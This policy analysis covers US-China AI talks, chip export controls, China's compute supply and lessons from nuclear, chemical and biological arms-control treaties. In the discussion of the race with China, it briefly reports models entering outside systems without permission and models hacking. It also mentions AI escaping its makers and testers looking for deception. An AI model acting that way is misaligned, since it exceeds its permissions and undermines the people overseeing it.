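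Another assumption is that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape its makers but treating it as a weapon that its owner can control when he discusses China. Amodei's partial answer is that Chinese projects might lose control where careful American ones would not. But Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before their models began hacking. American developers publish more about severe risks than Chinese developers do, but these incidents make it hard to assume that they have prevented them.

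The argument also rests on the assumption that China would refuse to slow down too. That may be true, but Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a mutual slowdown, so there is no refusal to cite. Trying to win is also risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

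Competition from China is a strong reason for the United States not to halt AI development alone for a long time, but a weak reason to avoid delays of a few weeks or months. It also gives little reason to oppose a slowdown that both countries accepted and could verify, except as a warning about cheating.

### Why Washington doubts Beijing

American officials often complain that China treats shared problems as bargaining chips, as Bill Drexel said after Bletchley. The clearest example came in August 2022, when Beijing cut military channels over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and also suspended climate talks, although the visit had nothing to do with the climate. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had explained the thinking a year earlier, when he told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation was an oasis and that a desert around it would sooner or later swallow it.

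The talks resumed about three months later, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, and in the meantime China kept building solar and wind power for its own reasons. A pause like this does limited harm to climate policy, but it would do much more to an incident channel, which is useful only if someone answers on the day of the incident.

Drexel's other suspicion was that China uses safety talks to gain time for its own developers. This would work only if the talks made the United States hold something back, and so far Washington has accepted no limit on its AI in return for them. The suspicion would be more serious if American officials began to postpone chip controls or other measures to keep a dialogue going. Drexel also told Henshall that Chinese leaders might support strict international rules if export controls convinced them they could not keep up, because the rules would hold the Americans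 back. A commitment made for this selfish reason could still be real, and Washington would not need to care much about the reason if inspectors could check compliance.

China may also not act on what it signs. Sihao Huang, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed out to Henshall that China does cutting-edge research on computer vision and uses it for surveillance at home, which he thought fit poorly with the values in many agreements it joins. Texts as vague as the Bletchley Declaration make it easy for China and other signatories to endorse values they don't follow.

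Some former American officials think talks are worthwhile even if Beijing is insincere. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and what its "successes and failures" are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that refusing to talk would keep the United States from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good answer to Americans who think talks are a favor to China. But it depends on Chinese officials saying something revealing, and they are less likely to do so once they have heard this argument.

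Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more cautious. She told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also proclaimed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it hard to take "aggressive action together". Her point applies much more to limits on development than to a warning about a runaway agent, because such a warning would embarrass the sender somewhat but do little harm to its competitive position.

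### Why Beijing doubts Washington

American officials have repeatedly said that the United States wants to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The United States imposed its first broad limits on AI chips three weeks later. Trump talks about winning, and Bessent, who runs the American side of the AI dialogue, has given a warning about a Chinese lead that Amodei endorsed. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to slow down together as a way to make the American lead permanent.

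Amodei's essays would do little to reassure a Chinese reader. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He speaks for a company, not the government, and he also praised the incident channel. But under this approach, China would have to accept a common pace while it was behind, and Washington would keep restricting the chips China would need to catch up.

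Beijing also has reason to suspect that Americans use safety concerns to sell their own AI. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it proved that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's measurements may have been sound, but a Chinese company would hesitate to give the agency early access to a model if a cabinet secretary might use the results to promote its American rivals. Britain's decision to leave China out of the testing agreement at Bletchley must have strengthened the impression that the tests served one side.

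Espionage makes each government trust the other less. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the US National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, now China's leading maker of AI chips. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that set the December deadlines. There may be good administrative reasons for that, but Chinese officials who heard Chu's argument for dialogue would assume, probably correctly, that American questions about safety also served the intelligence agencies. American officials would assume the same about Chinese questions, probably also correctly.

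China's hardest objection to answer is that American promises may not last. China helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program, and the United States abandoned it in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice, which weakens its complaint that China is the unreliable partner on climate. On his first day back in office, Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results.

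Xi still has reason to doubt that an American promise will last, even though Americans can fairly reply that Beijing also abandons arrangements it has accepted and that policy changes after elections are part of democracy. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but much harder to conclude because it would need the Senate's approval. Anything Trump promises on his own authority could lapse when his term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit as president.

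## Chip export controls as obstacle and bargaining tool

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its technology. They are also one of the few things Washington could relax in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export the most powerful AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and the machines for making advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule applies this requirement abroad, so a company that uses American tools to make a restricted chip in Taiwan needs an American license to sell it to China.

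BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-center chip generally needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some chips below that threshold also need one if they fit a lot of computing power into a small area. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most restricted chips, meaning it refuses the license unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it.

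### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first rule restricted chips only if they were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*, so the H800 then needed an export license.

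Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the computing power of its H200 chip but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington required a license for the chip in April 2025. Together, these have the computing power of only about 224,000 H100s. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model for users, because that task depends heavily on memory speed.

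The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule would have limited many countries to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump has tightened and loosened the controls on China. He stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December he announced that China could buy the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra, a site for law firms' briefings, reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and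 memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the applicant must list remote users based in China and several other countries.

Under these rules, a Chinese company could still legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was based in China. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

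The rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026, largely closes this route. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals only about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

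Trump left for Asia on the day of the release, and the rule took legal effect on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, therefore also runs a department that helped write the new chip restrictions.

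The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, AsiaOne reports. He attributed "a paucity of orders" to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Other evidence also suggests that orders are few. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump allowed the sales. Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

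Beijing has probably contributed to the shortage of orders, since it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its export ban. Chinese companies also had less need for H200s, which came with American testing and paperwork requirements, while they could rent faster chips in Malaysia.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies could use chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's supply. The figures below are in H100-equivalents.

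| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Most of the figures for legal imports and Chinese production come from company filings and sales estimates. For smuggling and rental, the analyst gave each unknown quantity a plausible range, drew values at random 200,000 times and looked at the spread of totals. One new case can change such an estimate considerably. After American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over a scheme worth about $2.5 billion, the central estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

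A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the second acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Epoch AI's higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000 through 2025, has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow in two ways. The first method adds up alleged diversions from court cases and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

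Customs records also suggest a large trade in restricted chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to trace other restricted chips to universities.

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's compute on these estimates. Most of that half is rented, which was generally legal before November, so it reflects a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. The controls have almost certainly reduced how much compute Chinese companies bought, though nobody can observe by how much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that these companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen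 over time. The November rule could have a larger effect than earlier ones because it applies to rental, China's largest single source of compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

China's own factories can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on chipmaking machines also limit SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, which can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress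 that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

The controls have therefore held back China's supply of compute much more than the ability of its models.

### Rare earths

China has developed a powerful means of retaliation. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in motors, missiles and factory machines. Its 2020 Export Control Law closely follows the American system.

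CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how both governments used their controls in 2025. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths to any country. In May, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped the exports entirely. The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In a June settlement, China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted the new restrictions and agreed to license the H20.

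The same thing happened that autumn. Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and China claimed authority over foreign products containing its rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips. Each side then suspended its measure for a year. The wider trade truce now runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng.

Beijing can retaliate against new chip controls by restricting rare-earth exports. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Washington had effectively taken no new export control measures that might affect China since the autumn truce, though existing controls stayed in force. The November rule was therefore a notable departure. China showed that its threat is credible in January, when it imposed controls on Japan. Rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in the first two months.

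This leverage will weaken if other countries build mines and refineries, just as American leverage will weaken if Huawei's chips improve. When either government uses its controls, it gives the other a reason to become less dependent on it. In 2025, for example, Washington blocked sales of chip-design software to China for only a few weeks, but Beijing kept trying to develop Chinese alternatives afterwards.

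### Copying American models

A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without importing or renting any, by distilling American models. It opens accounts with an American AI company, often through intermediaries, asks the company's models large numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

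Account records can show that someone collected the answers, but not how much those answers improved the Chinese models. If each exchange produced 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a frontier model. But good answers to hard questions can be much more useful for training than ordinary web pages, so the effect could still have been large.

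The law on distillation is also unclear. It can break a company's terms of service, and some American lawmakers want to treat it as industrial espionage. But American developers trained their own models on books and websites without most authors' permission, which gives Beijing an easy reply to accusations of theft.

The dispute could interfere with safety cooperation. American companies hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly to make copying harder, but safety testers would want to read that reasoning for signs of deception. Washington has also begun to restrict access to the models themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A joint testing program would have to exempt Chinese officials from such limits while Chinese companies are being accused of copying.

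### Do the controls prevent an agreement or help with one?

Critics argue that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Washington has given Beijing some grounds to think so. The January rule on the H200 cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". According to CSIS, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its main blacklist from 2014 to 2018, but 264 in 2024. Many of these had helped Russia evade export controls, but the number still makes it harder to present the policy as narrow.

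Beijing has mostly not canceled meetings or withdrawn from agreements after new restrictions, which suggests that the controls have not turned it against safety talks. China came to Bletchley two weeks after the October 2023 rule. In December 2024, little more than two weeks after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. Beijing retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not withdraw from the statement. In November 2026, two days after the release of the rental rule, Xi called for more coordination on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), and he met Trump the following day.

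Beijing has broken off contact more often over Taiwan than over chip controls. It did so after Pelosi's visit, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks over American arms sales to the island. Chip controls may have had a less visible effect. Chinese officials complained about them at the 2024 talks in Geneva, and a second round of the Geneva talks never took place. The controls may also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on AI development, but this is untested because Washington has not proposed any.

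One argument for using the controls as leverage is that Washington can trade chips for commitments. It can trade them for something, since Beijing resumed rare-earth exports in 2025 as part of a deal that included sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. But there is no public record of either government trading chips for a commitment on AI safety, and when Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, he asked for a 25% fee.

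CSIS argues that these trades also give allies and rivals reason to doubt a government's motives, because it calls a control essential to national security and then exchanges it for economic concessions. Trading chips for safety commitments would at least be easier to reconcile with the national security justification. But the weak demand for the H200 suggests that Beijing would not concede much to get it. The newest chips and the machines to make them would be worth more to China, but Washington is much less willing to offer them.

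The other claim is that a country that is behind has a reason to accept limits that apply to every country. If so, China should have become more interested in limits as its share of compute fell. Instead, it has campaigned for equal access and open-source models, founded its own international organization and invested in domestic chips. None of its proposals described so far would cap training compute. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier and Chinese leaders may not believe they are losing. They might see more value in a cap if the November rule works and Huawei remains short of memory.

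Rented compute would suit Washington better than chips in any trade of this kind. Once Nvidia has shipped a chip to China, the United States can't easily get it back if Beijing breaks its promise, whereas a data center in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes. Before November, Chinese companies could rent this compute without Washington's permission, so Washington had little to offer them. Now it could license a data center to serve Chinese customers for as long as China kept an agreement.

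Congress may limit Trump's ability to offer China chip licenses in return for a concession on AI safety. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Beijing would have little reason to make the concession if Congress might block the licenses.

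## What earlier arms-control treaties between rivals show

China and the United States have never concluded a bilateral treaty limiting weapons. But other rivals with as much reason for distrust have limited nuclear, biological and chemical weapons since 1945, and advocates of an AI agreement often cite those treaties. Some worked well and one failed badly, so it matters a great deal which of them an AI agreement would copy.

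### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear arms control became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power plants to bombs. The proposed AI agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their systems. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea. Academics had been making the comparison for some time, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes.

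*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the limits of the comparison. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the work on AI, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy nuclear policies.

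Two of the more detailed historical studies reach different conclusions. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945 and concluded that it would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how governments checked compliance with later nuclear agreements. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than the nuclear checks governments managed. The preparation he describes is considerable and includes developing secure, affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing what their owners use them for.

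### The Baruch Plan: who goes first

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to take over the dangerous parts of the technology. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage every atomic activity that threatened world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan would also have made inspection easier, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to work out its purpose.

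The two sides could not agree on the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, and Moscow would get no equivalent information at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who objected that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium and their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty's entry into force and to punish violations under their own laws.

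The commission adopted the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and Moscow could still block the plan in the Security Council. The plan never took effect, so no country had a chance to violate it.

A fairer sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily consider an agreement possible, or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans had also lost hope and were negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

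An AI plan could easily repeat the mistake of asking one side to concede first. If Washington asked Beijing to declare all its data centers while keeping US chip controls in place, Chinese officials would see this as much the same offer that Gromyko rejected.

### The Partial Test Ban: three inspections or seven

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, began as an attempt to ban all nuclear tests, after fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. Inspectors would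 have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

The governments then argued for years about the number of visits. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the usual American figure was 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Washington later lowered this to between eight and ten, and in April 1963 it proposed seven. President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of December 1962, but the Arms Control Association records that Moscow would permit two or three at most. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

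By then the two sides differed by as few as two inspections a year, so the number was probably not the real obstacle. Khrushchev was afraid to let inspectors in because, as he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought continued testing was central to national security, so they had reasons to oppose a full ban however many inspections it allowed.

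In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis had made both sides keener to agree, and both worried about more countries getting the bomb. But they reached agreement only by leaving out underground tests, because a ban on those would have required on-site inspections.

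Compliance with the Limited Test Ban Treaty was good but imperfect. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. Moscow held that the treaty covered only particles, while Washington thought it covered gases too. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" to keep these disputes out of public view. The treaty did a lot for public health but little to slow the arms race, and testing continued underground.

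### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: honest plants and secret ones

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, including China, keep them. All other members agree not to have them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a loosely worded promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without the bomb feared that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries. According to Baker, it was critical that nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection.

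Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors then count containers, take samples and install cameras. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, much less than the cost of a large AI data center.

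Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb as a member, though North Korea left the treaty and then built one. Baker found no case in which a country tried to take a bomb's worth of material from an inspected plant. Several cheaters instead built secret plants, which the original inspections were not designed to find. After Iraq came close to building a bomb this way, the International Atomic Energy Agency negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors visit suspicious sites. Even these inspections depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

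A perfect record at declared data centers would therefore prove little about undeclared ones. Baker also finds, more encouragingly, that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so governments don't need to design a complete system for AI at the start.

### The INF Treaty: counting to zero

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, nearly 2,700 in total. Each country listed its missiles and bases, and the other's inspectors counted and measured the missiles and watched their destruction. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. A generation earlier, Khrushchev had balked at more than three inspections a year.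 Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country.

By then, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted relief from an expensive arms race. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so Moscow had something specific to gain from their removal. A complete ban was also easier to inspect, because finding even one such missile after the deadline would have proved a violation, whereas a limit of 500 would have required inspectors to count every missile.

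In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that the monitoring was good enough. But Russia denied the charge and did not return to compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of the same kind of missile.

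### Germs and chemicals: the difference inspectors make

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The superpowers agreed fairly easily because they thought they were giving up little. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

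The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

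Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had complied for almost twenty years without being able to prove it to Soviet weapons officials like him. Negotiators later drafted inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but Washington rejected them in 2001, arguing that inspectors would put defense and commercial secrets at risk and would still miss cheaters.

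The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has much stronger checks. Its members must destroy their chemical weapons and open parts of their chemical industry to inspection. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by their risk and civilian uses, and plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it. During an inspection, a company can conceal trade secrets unrelated to compliance. Inspectors have verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 metric tons in all. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

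Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 but kept part of its program, and international investigators found that its air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a 2018 attack in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, but Russia denied responsibility. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none has done so.

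The end of the Cold War and revulsion at Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s helped make the Chemical Weapons Convention possible. Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to scrap most of their stocks. Chemical manufacturers also helped design the inspections, which made it harder for opponents to argue that the rules would ruin business.

### China's own record

China was the target of the first major nuclear arms-control effort it experienced. Kennedy's advisers hoped that the 1963 test ban would curb the Chinese nuclear program or at least isolate Beijing. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy told his negotiator to ask the Soviets about joint action against the program, but Khrushchev did not take up the hints. China refused to sign the treaty, tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980. When Washington protested about a test in 1976,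 a Chinese diplomat replied that the United States, which had conducted such tests itself, "had no credentials" to complain.

China spent years attacking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and joined only in March 1992, almost 24 years after it opened for signature. It joined as one of the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, less than two months after what it said was its last test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban.

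China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical sites several hundred times. China and the United States, the two biggest AI powers, therefore already accept foreign inspectors in a large private industry. China also has a reason to prefer neutral inspectors to American accusations. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in a Saudi port found none.

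China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) summarizes China's long-standing argument that its forces are too far behind those of Russia and the United States to be included. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but they did not meet again before Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024.

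New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial critical of President Trump, notes that he turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China.

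On November 19, the day of the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Xi, Putin and Trump held the first meeting of its kind. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. This could be a real change of position, or Xi may just have wanted a pleasant meeting. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. If Trump's account is accurate, China had not dropped the condition. No negotiations on limits have begun.

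A dispute over nuclear testing shows how hard it can be to check compliance with a limit at very small scales. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with the force of 10 tons of TNT. That is 500 times smaller than the five-kiloton underground tests that the Geneva experts expected to detect in most cases. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the two governments have quietly discussed the charge. CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. The test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but outsiders have little chance of settling whether this one happened.

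The record suggests that China will join a treaty that binds every member equally or confirms a status it already has, but will resist one that would freeze it in an inferior position. America leads China in compute by about seven to one, which is close to its lead in warheads. If Beijing thinks about chips as it does about warheads, it will refuse a cap at current levels and ask the United States to cut first.

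### Testing the comparison feature by feature

Frontier AI resembles different weapons in different respects.

| Feature | Nuclear material | INF missiles | Toxic chemicals | Germs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, countable input | Yes | Yes | For some | No | Chips only |
| Cheap to copy | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
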